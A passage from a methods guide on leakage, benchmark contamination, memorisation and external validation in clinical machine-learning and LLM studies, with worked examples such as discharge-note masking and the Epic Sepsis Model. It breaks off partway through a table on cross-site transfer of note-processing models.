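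*Label leakage unmasked* (2026) covers a more extreme case, in autism screening. The labels come from a questionnaire whose answers are also among the inputs. For toddlers, the answers determine the label exactly, so a model only has to learn the scoring rule. Because the answers and the label date from the same moment, a rule based on time cannot separate them.

The best-known example for applicability is a model that predicted new cases of high blood pressure within the next year. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) objected that its inputs included drugs for high blood pressure, and Kapoor and Narayanan use this objection in their catalogue of leaks. A prescription from last month passes the "no time machine" rule, but a patient who already takes such a drug has probably been diagnosed, and a clinic doesn't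 need a model to find that patient. Excluding these patients often makes more sense than deleting the drug from their records, because the model is of no use for them either way.

Antibiotics raise a similar problem in sepsis studies. A doctor who starts them already suspects an infection, so a model may score well by detecting treatment that staff have already begun. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a 2026 review, recommends repeating the analysis with an outcome definition that excludes antibiotics.

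### Decisions already written in the notes

Leaks are harder to remove from notes than from codes, because a team can delete a column of codes, but a leak in a note may be only three words long. If a surgeon writes "likely home POD1" on the day of an operation (POD1 is the first day after surgery), the note already contains a forecast of when the patient will leave.

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, tried to stop a model from relying on such phrases. The task was to predict whether a patient would go home the day after planned spine surgery. A follow-up by the same team, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, puts the data at 1,956 cases from one centre, with 438 next-day discharges. (The first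 paper gives a cohort of 1,251, which is the training set alone.)

Their audit began with BioClinicalBERT, a small language model trained on clinical text. They fine-tuned it on the full wording of notes that had passed a time filter. They then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to measure how strongly each token in the training notes affected the prediction. They masked any token that was in the top 1% by effect and also on a list of discharge terms such as "dc", "home" and "tomorrow". Finally, they trained the same model again on the masked notes and tested it on unmasked notes.

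| Inputs | AUROC | Precision | Sensitivity | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.093 |
| Masked notes | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.071 |
| Structured data, no notes | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.042 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Predicting the average 22% for every patient would score about 0.17. In a test set with 88 next-day discharges, like the study's, the masked model would find about 50 of them instead of 60, and false alarms would fall from about 38 to 26.

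Cho and colleagues conclude that masking made the model more cautious and better calibrated, with probabilities closer to the real frequencies. The results are consistent with this but don't show that removing leakage was the cause. The follow-up acknowledges that there was no comparison with masking random words. The team had also given the rarer outcome extra weight in training, which tends to make its predicted probability too high, so almost anything that made the model less confident could have improved the Brier score. With 88 discharges, each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.05 either way, so the drop of 0.03 may be chance.

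The masking also left in clues to the outcome. In the follow-up's own example, it removes only "tomorrow" from "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", and most readers could still guess the plan.

A second experiment combined masked notes with structured data such as procedure codes and laboratory results. Three of the four models then stopped predicting any next-day discharges at the usual 50% threshold. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the masking, but the masked and unmasked results cannot come from the same patients and labels. Predicting "no discharge" for everyone was right 96% of the time in the masked results, which implies that 4% of patients went home the next day, compared with 22% in the unmasked results. The Brier scores of 0.02 to 0.03 after masking are therefore not evidence of better calibration.

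The time filter may have a leak of its own. For patients who went home the next day, it kept only notes from the day of surgery. For everyone else, the methods sections exclude only notes from the day before discharge onwards, so a patient who stayed five days could contribute notes from several days after surgery. A mention of "postoperative day 3" would then reveal that the patient had not gone home on day 1. This is the same mistake as in the sepsis example, and masking discharge words does not remove it. (The follow-up also describes the input as operative-day notes only, in which case the problem would not arise.)

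Whether "likely home POD1" should count as leakage is debatable. If the surgeon wrote it before the prediction was made, the information was available at that point. A model that repeats it gives the surgeon no new information, but it could help a bed manager who has no time to read forty charts. Cho and colleagues accept that their method cannot separate invalid clues from legitimate planning. A model for bed managers should be compared with a simple search for phrases like "home tomorrow", because the hospital doesn't need a model that does no better than the search.

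A team using an off-the-shelf LLM cannot mask the training notes, and the model can already interpret "home tomorrow" without fine-tuning. The team therefore has to address such wording in the notes it puts in the prompt.

### Checking each input

Suppose the hypothetical hospital team, which wants to predict death from admission notes, also adds some structured data. It could check its inputs in four steps.

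1. Fix the moment of prediction before looking at any results. "On admission" could mean the first minute or the first day. The team chooses six hours after arrival for every patient, leaves out those who have already died or gone home, and counts only later deaths in hospital.

2. Give every input a time of availability. Ramadan and colleagues recommend the time at which the record system stored the information. A blood sample taken at hour 5 is no use at hour 6 if the result arrives at hour 7. They also want papers to include a short statement of where each kind of input came from and when it was available. The team's could look like this:

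| Input | Available at hour 6? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Yes | Keep |
| Blood results | If stored by then | Keep those, drop later ones |
| Diagnosis codes from this stay | No | Drop |
| Diagnosis codes from earlier stays | If final before arrival | Keep those |
| Admission note | Only the version stored by then | Drop later edits |
| Do-not-resuscitate order | For some patients | Keep if stored by then, and rerun without it |

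Free text often lacks reliable timestamps. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, where they replayed real hospital stays to language models day by day. They used a model to break each account of a stay into events, each with a word-for-word quotation and the day on which the fact became knowable. When the day was uncertain, they released the event on the latest plausible one, so that a mistake would withhold information rather than leak it. They also withheld the clinicians' own assessments, plans and discharge orders. Withholding these is stricter than most studies need, because a doctor at the bedside can read a colleague's plan.

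3. Inspect the strongest predictors with a clinician who knows how the hospital writes its notes. For a model behind an API, the team can delete a phrase, send the note again and see how far the prediction moves. It should also search the notes for the outcome in ordinary words. The team behind *Note2Narr* (2026), a system that writes narratives from school counsellors' notes, found no label codes and no complete label copied word for word. But when it searched for a severity term close to the name of the condition, as in "moderate depression", it found the student's true label in 14 of 224 cases. Phrases such as "diagnosed with" appeared in 47.

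4. Rerun without the doubtful inputs, on the same patients and with the same settings. If the team masks words, it should also do a run that masks as many random words, which Cho and colleagues lacked. Suppose the AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.87 when the team replaces the final notes with the versions stored by hour 6. Then 0.87 is the result, because no hospital could have had the final notes in time. If it falls again, to 0.84, without the do-not-resuscitate orders, the paper should give both figures. Those orders did exist at hour 6, but the doctors who signed them already knew that the patient might die.

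## Checking whether the model has seen the test questions before

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training text. This kind of leak can occur even when a team only sends exam questions to an off-the-shelf model and trains nothing itself, because the developer may have trained the model on those questions. Developers collect text from websites that contain exam questions, case reports and public datasets.

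When training text is public, anyone can search it for test questions. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) cites a search of Dolma 1.6, an open text collection, that found overlaps with 99.21% of the test questions in MedQA, a widely used set of US licensing-exam questions. But the search counted runs of eight matching words, and exam questions share many stock phrases, so some of the overlaps may be only generic wording. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which presents a medical reasoning model, reports that 8 of 12 suspiciously similar pairs of training and test examples had, on inspection, only generic wording in common.

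Teams that fine-tune a model should search their own training text for test questions. *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning* excluded 4,015 of 30,058 training examples (13.4%) because the question matched one in a public medical test set. Only 188 were exact matches; the rest shared a run of 13 words. As the team notes, this does not address questions the original model had already learned.

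Outsiders can't search the training text of most commercial models, so they look for signs of memory in the model's behaviour.

| Method | What the tester needs | Common cause of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Compare scores before and after the training cutoff | Dated questions and the model's cutoff | Newer questions are harder |
| Ask the model to continue a question | The exact wording | Formulaic text |
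| Ask it to rebuild a question from the answer choices | Choices specific to that question | The choices give the question away |
| Ordering test | The released order and the model's token probabilities | The dataset is sorted by content |
| Min-K%++ | Token probabilities and something to compare them with | Some answers are easy for any model |

The last two rarely work on commercial models, because many vendors do not provide the probabilities.

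### Scores before and after the cutoff

The training cutoff is the date a model's training text ends. A model can't have seen questions written after that date, so if memory was raising its score, its accuracy should be lower on those questions than on earlier ones.

Cirkel and colleagues tried this with 24 German licensing exams from 2019 to 2024, which they got directly from the institute that sets them. Three open-weight models had cutoffs between the spring and autumn exams of 2024. On the exam that students take after their fifth year, these models lost 1.03, 2.80 and 3.35 percentage points from spring to autumn. Three commercial models whose cutoffs came well after both exams also lost between 2.26 and 3.76 points, so the drop probably reflects a harder autumn exam rather than memory of the spring questions. This comparison is not very sensitive, though. For the model that lost 3.35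 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 7.24 to a gain of 0.14.

Without such control models, a drop in scores is hard to interpret. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities. On cases posted after their cutoff, 32 of the models scored lower than on the full set, by at most 3.99 points. Yan and colleagues say this confirms "pervasive data contamination risks", but they also cite outdated knowledge as a cause, and their comparison cannot separate the two. On cases from January 2026, giving the models medical reference texts raised Qwen3-14B's score from 8.68% to 15.47%, level with its score on the full set. GPT-5.2 gained only 0.33 points and stayed about two points below its full-set score. Missing knowledge may therefore explain most of Qwen3-14B's drop but little of GPT-5.2's.

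Accuracy also tends to be lower for newer knowledge, whatever the model's cutoff. In *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), models' average scores on medical questions were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found a similar decline for newer guidelines and concluded that the cutoff was not the only cause. It suggests that older guidelines have had longer to spread through the literature. A gradual decline over many years is therefore weak evidence of contamination. The evidence is much better when one model's scores drop suddenly at its cutoff and models with later cutoffs show no drop at that date.

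The group of questions from after a model's training cutoff is often too small to show whether a drop in score is real. On *CGBench* (2025), a clinical genetics benchmark, GPT-4o's precision on one task fell from 0.393 before the cutoff to 0.267 after it, with a stated uncertainty of 0.114 on the second figure. The team calls the drop modest, but it is about a third of the original score and could also be mostly noise. Brodeur and colleagues had the same problem with their 34 later journal cases.

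Cutoff dates can be wrong too. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates them by asking about unpredictable news events and finding the date at which correct answers stop. This works best on models that decline to answer when they don't know. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions about events after its estimated cutoff. A small Gemma model declined only 13% and guessed at the rest, and some guesses can be mistaken for knowledge.

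### Asking the model to continue a question

*MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* gave models the first half of each question, asked for the second half, and measured how closely the characters matched the original. OpenAI's models had a median similarity of 20% to 25%, and several open-weight models scored higher. A near-perfect match is strong evidence that the model has seen the question, but a poor match is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model may remember an answer without remembering the wording, and some vendors train their models not to recite text.

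A model's completion will partly match the original text even if the model has never seen it, so the test needs a baseline. *A systematic evaluation and benchmarking of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* tested eight models by having them complete abstracts from before and after their cutoffs. Average similarity to the originals was about 13.5% in both groups, which suggests that the models were writing plausible text rather than reciting abstracts they had memorized.

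In a related quiz, the model must pick the original question out of several paraphrases. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) used this quiz and found negligible contamination, but the standard prompt names the dataset to help the model recall it, and these exam questions had no well-known name.

Testing models on clean questions gives some indication of how much contamination raised their scores, which detection alone does not show. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* estimated that 25.2% of the test questions were contaminated for Google's MedGemma-27B and 11.8% for Llama-3.3-70B, with much lower shares for three other models. On 200 clean questions, answer accuracy fell notably for those two but not for most models, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the drop. Scores for the models' reasoning, graded against explanations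 newly written by experts, hardly changed.

### Rebuilding the question from its answer choices

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) is the most detailed medical study of this problem. It tested 14 models, 12 of which are covered in the main analyses, on 3,076 questions: 1,273 from MedQA, 1,000 from Indian entrance exams (MedMCQA), 500 about research abstracts (PubMedQA) and 303 from a board-preparation site (MedBullets). Each model answered the questions in multiple-choice form, then answered them without the choices, and finally tried to write each question from the choices alone. Another LLM, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the free-text answers and the rebuilt questions. The second and third tasks excluded PubMedQA, where the choices are always yes, no or maybe, leaving 2,576 questions.

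The two strongest models rebuilt 26.8% and 25.9% of the questions, and the weakest rebuilt 9.3%. These rates may not reflect memorization, because the judge only required a rebuilt question to test the same knowledge, not to reproduce the particular patient's case, which nobody could guess by chance. If the four answer options are all gout drugs, the question is probably about gout, and a model with more medical knowledge will make better guesses.

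Accuracy was 81.0% on questions the models could not reconstruct and 88.4% on those they could. If memory explained the high scores, accuracy on the first group should have been much lower. Even if memory caused the whole 7.4-point gap, removing its effect would lower mean accuracy only from 82.3% to 81.0%.

Several further checks in the supplement point away from memory:

- Two automated raters read 120 of the accepted questions. Both thought that 107 could be inferred from the choices and textbook knowledge, and neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original.
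- When the models had to complete 180 half-questions, naming the dataset did not help. Similarity was 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it, on a scale of 100. Near-verbatim completions were rare, at 10 of 2,160 with the name and 4 of 2,160 without.
- When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, being able to rebuild it no longer predicted a correct answer (odds ratio 1.07, p = 0.43). The 7.4-point gap may therefore exist because easy questions are also easy to rebuild. It would also vanish in this comparison if every model had seen the same questions, so the check is not conclusive.

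The questions that every model missed are another hint that the models had not memorised the answer keys. All 12 models missed 107 of the 3,076 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. An automated audit judged the keyed answer to be wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another choice on 65 of the 107. A model that had memorised the keys would have given the keyed answers anyway.

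The study lacks an important control: it did not test whether the models could rebuild questions written after all their training cutoffs. The share they rebuilt would show how much of the 25% is inference. A model that fails to rebuild a question may still have memorized its answer, so the 81.0% score may still reflect some leakage. The results rule out the claim that these models pass exams mainly by reciting questions they can reproduce, but memorization could still have a smaller effect on scores.

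### How much the answer choices help

Removing the answer choices made far more difference. Mean accuracy for the 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost between 24 and 40 percentage points.

| Questions | With choices | Without choices |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 88.0% | 59.3% |
| MedMCQA | 76.3% | 40.7% |
| MedBullets | 78.0% | 49.6% |
| All 2,576 | 82.3% | 50.9% |

Given four choices, a model can rule out implausible ones or recognise an answer it would not have produced, even if the question is new. This problem is therefore different from contamination. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures the ability to use the choices. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found that altering licensing exam questions lowered scores by amounts that did not match the estimated contamination, which supports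 a similar distinction.

The 31-point drop is also an imperfect measure of missing knowledge, because some questions make no sense without their answer choices. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a baby tooth, and a model could give a true statement that isn't the one in the key.

The models also wrote less without the answer choices. MedGemma 27B, which lost 37.6 points, went from about 1,600 tokens per question to about 180, including the question itself, so it can hardly have reasoned at all without the choices. Shorter reasoning can't fully explain the lower scores, because Qwen 3.7 Plus still used about 1,950 tokens per question and lost 28.9 points.

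A study that wants to claim that a model can name the right diagnosis unaided has to test it without the choices.

### Two tests that use the model's probabilities

The ordering test relies on the fact that public datasets come in a fixed order. If a model has never seen a dataset, that order should be no more probable to it than a shuffled one. If it trained on the file, each question may help it predict the next. The tester adds up the log-probabilities of the text in the released order, repeats this for many shuffles, and calculates:

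p = (1 + number of shuffled orders scoring at least as high as the released order) / (number of shuffles + 1)

If 4 of 10,000 shuffles score at least as high as the released order, p = 5 / 10,001, or about 0.0005. A small p-value means that the model assigns the released order an unusually high probability, but it doesn't identify which questions the model has seen.

Min-K%++ scores one question at a time. For each token, the tester takes the log-probability that the model gave it, subtracts the mean log-probability of all possible next tokens, and divides by the standard deviation of those log-probabilities. The score is the average of the lowest K% of these values, often the lowest 20%. Memorised text scores higher because even its hardest tokens are fairly predictable, whereas unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens that the model considered very unlikely. No fixed score separates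 seen from unseen text, so the tester needs a reference score for comparison.

### Four detectors on medical images

In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) tested both methods and two others on four open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. They used three public benchmarks, SLAKE-En, PathVQA and VQA-RAD, and later added a fifth model and 4,999 questions from a public copy of OmniMedVQA. Their control was BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no record of training on medical questions. If a detector also flags BLIP-2, it is probably detecting something other than memorized test questions.

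| Detector | What it flagged | After the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Test images that closely resemble published medical figures | 19.8% of SLAKE-En images | The resemblance is real, but nearly all matches show different patients |
| Ordering test | One model on SLAKE-En, one on PathVQA, all five on OmniMedVQA | The PathVQA result failed, because BLIP-2 gave it too |
| Min-K%++, compared with the other models | Two models on SLAKE-En, each on about 24% of questions | Failed: BLIP-2 behaved the same way |
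| Overlap between models' 25 easiest questions | The same two models, with identical lists on SLAKE-En | Failed: BLIP-2 had the same list |

The Min-K%++ comparison failed because Xu and colleagues used the median score of the other three models as the baseline, subtracting it from each model's score. Two of the four models had low scores across SLAKE-En, so the median for either of the other two was always a low score. This made it look as if those two models had seen easy yes-or-no questions before. Xu and colleagues advise against using this comparison or the overlap of easiest questions without an outside control.

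The image result is also less serious than the 19.8% figure suggests. Only 19 images were flagged, and when Xu and colleagues looked at every flagged pair, they found at most one possible duplicate. The other pairs showed the same kind of scan of different people. Models did not assign noticeably higher probability to the correct answers on the flagged images.

VQA-RAD showed no sign of contamination in either the image search or the ordering test. Xu and colleagues recommend it as the safer choice and advise readers to treat the OmniMedVQA copy as contaminated. However, VQA-RAD has only 451 questions, which gave the ordering test less data than any other dataset did.

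That last recommendation needs more support. BLIP-2's p = 1.000 on OmniMedVQA means that practically every shuffle scored at least as high as the released order, which is as rare by chance as a p-value near zero. Xu and colleagues call this result clean, but the order seems to affect BLIP-2's scores too, in the opposite direction. They also write that they can test new shuffles from saved scores for single questions without running the model again. If so, the test can detect only whether easy and hard questions follow some pattern in the file, not whether one question helps the model predict the next. The ordering results justify a closer look at these datasets but don't yet prove that any model trained on them.

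### What medically trained models remember

Models memorise some of the medical text they are trained on. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, tested models whose medical training text was known. They gave each model 50 tokens from a document and checked whether its continuation reproduced 30 consecutive tokens of the original. Meditron-7B, which was trained on clinical guidelines, did so in 10.48% of cases, compared with 1.23% for Llama 2, the general model it was built from. The larger Meditron-70B did so in 21.78%. Much of this memorisation is harmless, since 192 of the 400 longer guideline passages that the team read were the same website disclaimer.

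The result on MIMIC-III matters more for clinical studies. Me-LLaMA-13B, which was trained on those hospital notes, reproduced 30 tokens in 15.32% of cases, compared with 0.10% for a smaller Llama 2 model. A team that tests Me-LLaMA on MIMIC-III notes may be testing it on its own training data, even if the team splits the patients carefully.

Most of this memorized text remains after further training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meditron-7B on exam questions and compared the guideline passages it could reproduce before and after. Of all the passages that either version reproduced, both reproduced 72% when the prompt was 50 tokens long and 87% when it was 500.

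They also fine-tuned models on exam questions, then removed one answer choice from each question and asked the models to fill it in. Med-Llama-3 reproduced 15.02% of the missing MedQA choices word for word, compared with 6.45% for the general Llama 3. But gpt-oss-20B reproduced 14.15% before the team fine-tuned it and 18.76% afterwards. Either many choices are easy to guess or OpenAI had already trained the model on MedQA, and this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

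A model can memorise its training records and also improve on patients it has not seen. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale, its first diagnosis was right for 54.8% of separate test patients, up from 48.6%. The model also reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information from the training records, including 901 names.

### What an author can do

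The best protection is to use cases that no developer could have collected, such as records that have never left the hospital or questions that clinicians write for the study. For *MedFact*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking test from a company's unreleased medical texts. If a team publishes its questions, the protection ends with the next generation of models, so it is worth keeping some unpublished.

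A test on new questions needs enough of them to detect a drop in accuracy. *MedAgent-R1* reports that its model scored 73.0% on 100 questions written by physicians for the study, against an average of 75.12% on public benchmarks. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 81%, so the result does not rule out inflation from memorization, although the paper says it does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, a study needs about 1,100 questions on each side of the training cutoff. For a fall from 80% to 70%, it needs about 290 on each side.

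Every item needs a source and the date it first became public, which may be well before the date on the journal page. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a set of tasks based on recent biomedical papers, checked preprint servers, online publication and print issues, and excluded 95 candidate papers that had an earlier preprint. It used only papers that came out after June 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models it tested. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date is no substitute for checking publication dates, because models use the later knowledge anyway.

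A quick web search for the test questions is not enough to rule out that a model has seen them, because its developer may have collected pages that have since disappeared or that search engines do not index. *PersianMedQA* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) searched for fewer than 50 of its 20,785 exam questions and found few exact matches. Its comparison of scores by exam year is more useful, and showed no drop for 2023 and 2024.

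Authors should then report accuracy separately for items from before and after the cutoff, with the number in each group and, if possible, results from a control model with a later cutoff. If every item predates the cutoff, they must state that this check is impossible. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* states this for its 67 textbook cases. Its team adds that comparisons between models should be safer than absolute scores. That is true only if all the models have seen the cases to a similar degree, and MedGemma-27B and Llama-3.3-70B show how much models can differ.

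Leakage is unlikely to have affected the invented hospital team's main result, since its admission notes were never public. Its exam score of over 90% is more doubtful. If the team wants to keep that score, the paper could state, as checklist items on the independence of test data require: "We used 1,100 exam questions first published before the model's training cutoff and 1,100 published after it. Accuracy was 92% and 88%. A control model with a cutoff later than all the questions scored 93% and 90%." The control model also scored 3 points lower on the newer questions, so memorization explains at most about one point of the tested model's 4-point drop. With this many questions, a one-point difference could easily be chance.

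## Testing the model on patients from other places and times

Splitting the data by patient and removing leaks gives a fair score for one hospital, but it doesn't show how the model will do at another hospital, or at the same one two years later. A model can come to depend on the habits of one hospital's doctors, or on its record system, without anybody noticing.

### Four kinds of validation

| Validation | Test patients | Problems it can reveal |
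|---|---|---|
| Internal | Other patients from the development hospital, same years | The model has memorised its training patients |
| Temporal | Later patients at the development hospital | New codes, note templates, treatments or kinds of patient |
| Geographic | Patients at another hospital, with the developers running the test | Dependence on local wording, record systems or case mix |
| Fully external | Patients at another hospital, usually from later years, with a separate team running the test | All of these, plus steps that work only when the developers do them |

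A hospital's case mix is how many of its patients have the condition, how ill they are and what else is wrong with them.

Jiang and colleagues did a temporal validation when they kept test sets from later dates. Grundmann, Papaioannou and colleagues (2024), in *Data Drift in Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes*, did another by applying models trained on MIMIC-III notes to the newer MIMIC-IV. In between, documentation standards had changed and ICD-9 codes had given way to ICD-10. (The two databases share the years 2008 to 2012, so a clean temporal test has to leave those admissions out.)

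A lower score at a second hospital can come from flaws in the original evaluation. Patient overlap between the training and test sets and label leakage raise the score at the original hospital, but often not at the second. A large drop is therefore also a reason to recheck the original split and inputs.

### What counts as external for an off-the-shelf model

A sensible rule is to count a hospital as external only if its patients had no influence on any part of the system being tested. That system is usually more than a model such as GPT-4o. It also includes a prompt and perhaps some example cases, a threshold and a document store, which somebody chose, often by trying alternatives on local notes. If nobody at the hospital trained GPT-4o, a team can fairly call a test of the model alone external, but not a test of a system whose other parts were chosen using that hospital's notes.

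Prompts developed at one hospital can perform worse at another. In *From Prompt Optimization to Multi-Dimensional Credibility Evaluation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that turn liver MRI findings into a diagnostic conclusion. They compared versions on 15,127 reports from one hospital in Chongqing, where the best composite score was 0.7615 out of 1. On 1,009 reports from another hospital, the unchanged prompts scored between 0.615 and 0.691. After the team added local terms and example reports, the scores rose to 0.774 and 0.768.

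Wang and colleagues conclude that their approach generalises across centres. Their method of writing a prompt did generalise, but the finished prompt scored much lower at another centre. Differences in how hospitals write their conclusions may explain some of the drop, because 40% of the composite score measures how closely the text resembles the hospital's own conclusions, and only 20% measures whether it includes the right diagnoses.

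A new dataset may still come from the same institution as the original data. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) added site-specific instructions to prompts that find names and other identifying details in notes, then checked the results on 49 notes from other specialties. Those notes came from the same institution so, as the paper acknowledges, they do not show whether the instructions would work elsewhere.

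A document store is harder to freeze, because one hospital's protocols may be useless at another. The team can instead freeze the rules for which kinds of document go in, how the program splits them and how many pieces it retrieves. The new hospital then fills the store with its own documents before anyone sees a result.

A public database can serve as the "other hospital" only if the model was not trained on its data. Me-LLaMA was trained on notes from MIMIC-III, so MIMIC-III is not an external site for it.

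### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known external validation of a hospital prediction tool tested a regression formula for predicting sepsis, not a language model. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released the formula in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed* in Becker's Hospital Review.

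*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published by University of Michigan researchers in 2021, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic disputed the study.

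Some of the gap comes from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but calls a definition based only on billing codes "imprecise". *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's use of antibiotics as an input among the possible reasons for its poor results. The drop might have been smaller if the Michigan team had kept Epic's definition. But doctors need a warning before they recognise sepsis themselves, so the Michigan test was closer to what they wanted to know.

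*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC in tests at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, as good as Epic had reported. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) ran one of these tests at two county emergency departments and described it in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

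Epic released a second version in November 2022. As *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, it trains on each hospital's own data and uses Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines suspected infection with organ dysfunction. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems:

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
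|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

These AUROCs are in line with Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. However, all four systems had tuned it on their own past patients, so by the definitions above, this is temporal validation by an independent team at four sites. Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on the untuned model, so this study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the tuning.

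Even after tuning, no single threshold suits all four sites. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model did better where a larger share of sepsis cases began in the emergency department (72% at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth, against 39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon). Sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay is harder to predict.

The table also leaves out some patients whose sepsis a hospital would still have to detect. On Epic's advice, the team ignored scores from the first hour when the patient had no blood count yet, which excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases and 10% of Emory's.

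As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Running an external test

1. Freeze the model snapshot, the prompt with its examples, the threshold and the code that reads the answers. Store a dated copy before the new hospital's data arrive.

2. Choose sites that differ in language, note style, record system and case mix. A sister hospital with the same templates is an easy test. The differences can be large: in *FoMoH* (2025), patients at Columbia's medical centre had an average of 118.4 distinct recorded events a year, against 28.6 at Stanford. A model trained on Stanford's structured records did consistently worse at Columbia than the same kind of model trained there. Each site also needs enough patients. Estimating a sensitivity of 85% to within 5 points either way takes about 200 patients with the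 condition, or 10,000 admissions if 2% of patients have it.

3. Report each site separately. A pooled score hides the worst site and gives the most weight to the largest. In the Epic study, 46% of the encounters came from MetroHealth, which also had the highest AUROC.

4. Report calibration as well as the AUROC.

5. Give the result of the frozen system first. If the hospital then adjusts anything, say what, and test again on patients who played no part in the adjustment.

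For the invented team, such a report could read: "At hospital B (12,000 admissions, 480 deaths), the frozen system had an AUROC of 0.81, a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 90%. Mean predicted risk was 2.6%, and 4.0% of patients died. We then recalibrated the risks on admissions from January to June and tested the system again on admissions from July to December. Mean predicted risk was 4.1%, and 3.9% of patients died."

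### When fewer patients have the condition

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% at two hospitals. At the first, 20% of patients have the condition. At the second, only 2% do. For every 1,000 patients:

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 170 | 17 |
| Flagged in error | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 68% | 15% |

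The AUROC can be identical at both hospitals because it does not depend on how common the condition is. But if the software displays a 68% risk for every flagged patient, doctors at the second hospital will overestimate the risk more than fourfold.

If only the frequency of the condition has changed, the predictions can be corrected by multiplying each patient's predicted odds by the ratio of the second hospital's odds of the condition to the first's. Those odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, at the first hospital and 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204, at the second, which gives a ratio of about 0.082. A predicted risk of 68% is odds of 2.125, which become 0.173, or a risk of 15%.

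A hospital with fewer cases may also see milder ones, which are harder to detect, so sensitivity falls as well. A paper should therefore compare predicted with observed risk across the whole range, usually in a calibration curve. If the language model only answers yes or no, there are no predicted risks to check, and the paper should at least report the share of flags that were correct at each site.

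### Language models that moved to another health system

Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, moved models in both directions between the United States and Pakistan. They took four small medical language models and fine-tuned each one twice, once on public US notes and once on notes from the Shaukat Khanum cancer hospital network in Pakistan. The models had to mark every problem, test and treatment in a note. Six clinicians had labelled 200 Pakistani notes, one per patient, of which 120 went to training, 20 to tuning and 60 to the test. The scores are F1:

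| Model | Tuned on US notes, tested on US notes | Tuned on US notes, tested in Pakistan | Tuned and tested in Pakistan | Tuned in Pakistan, tested on US notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
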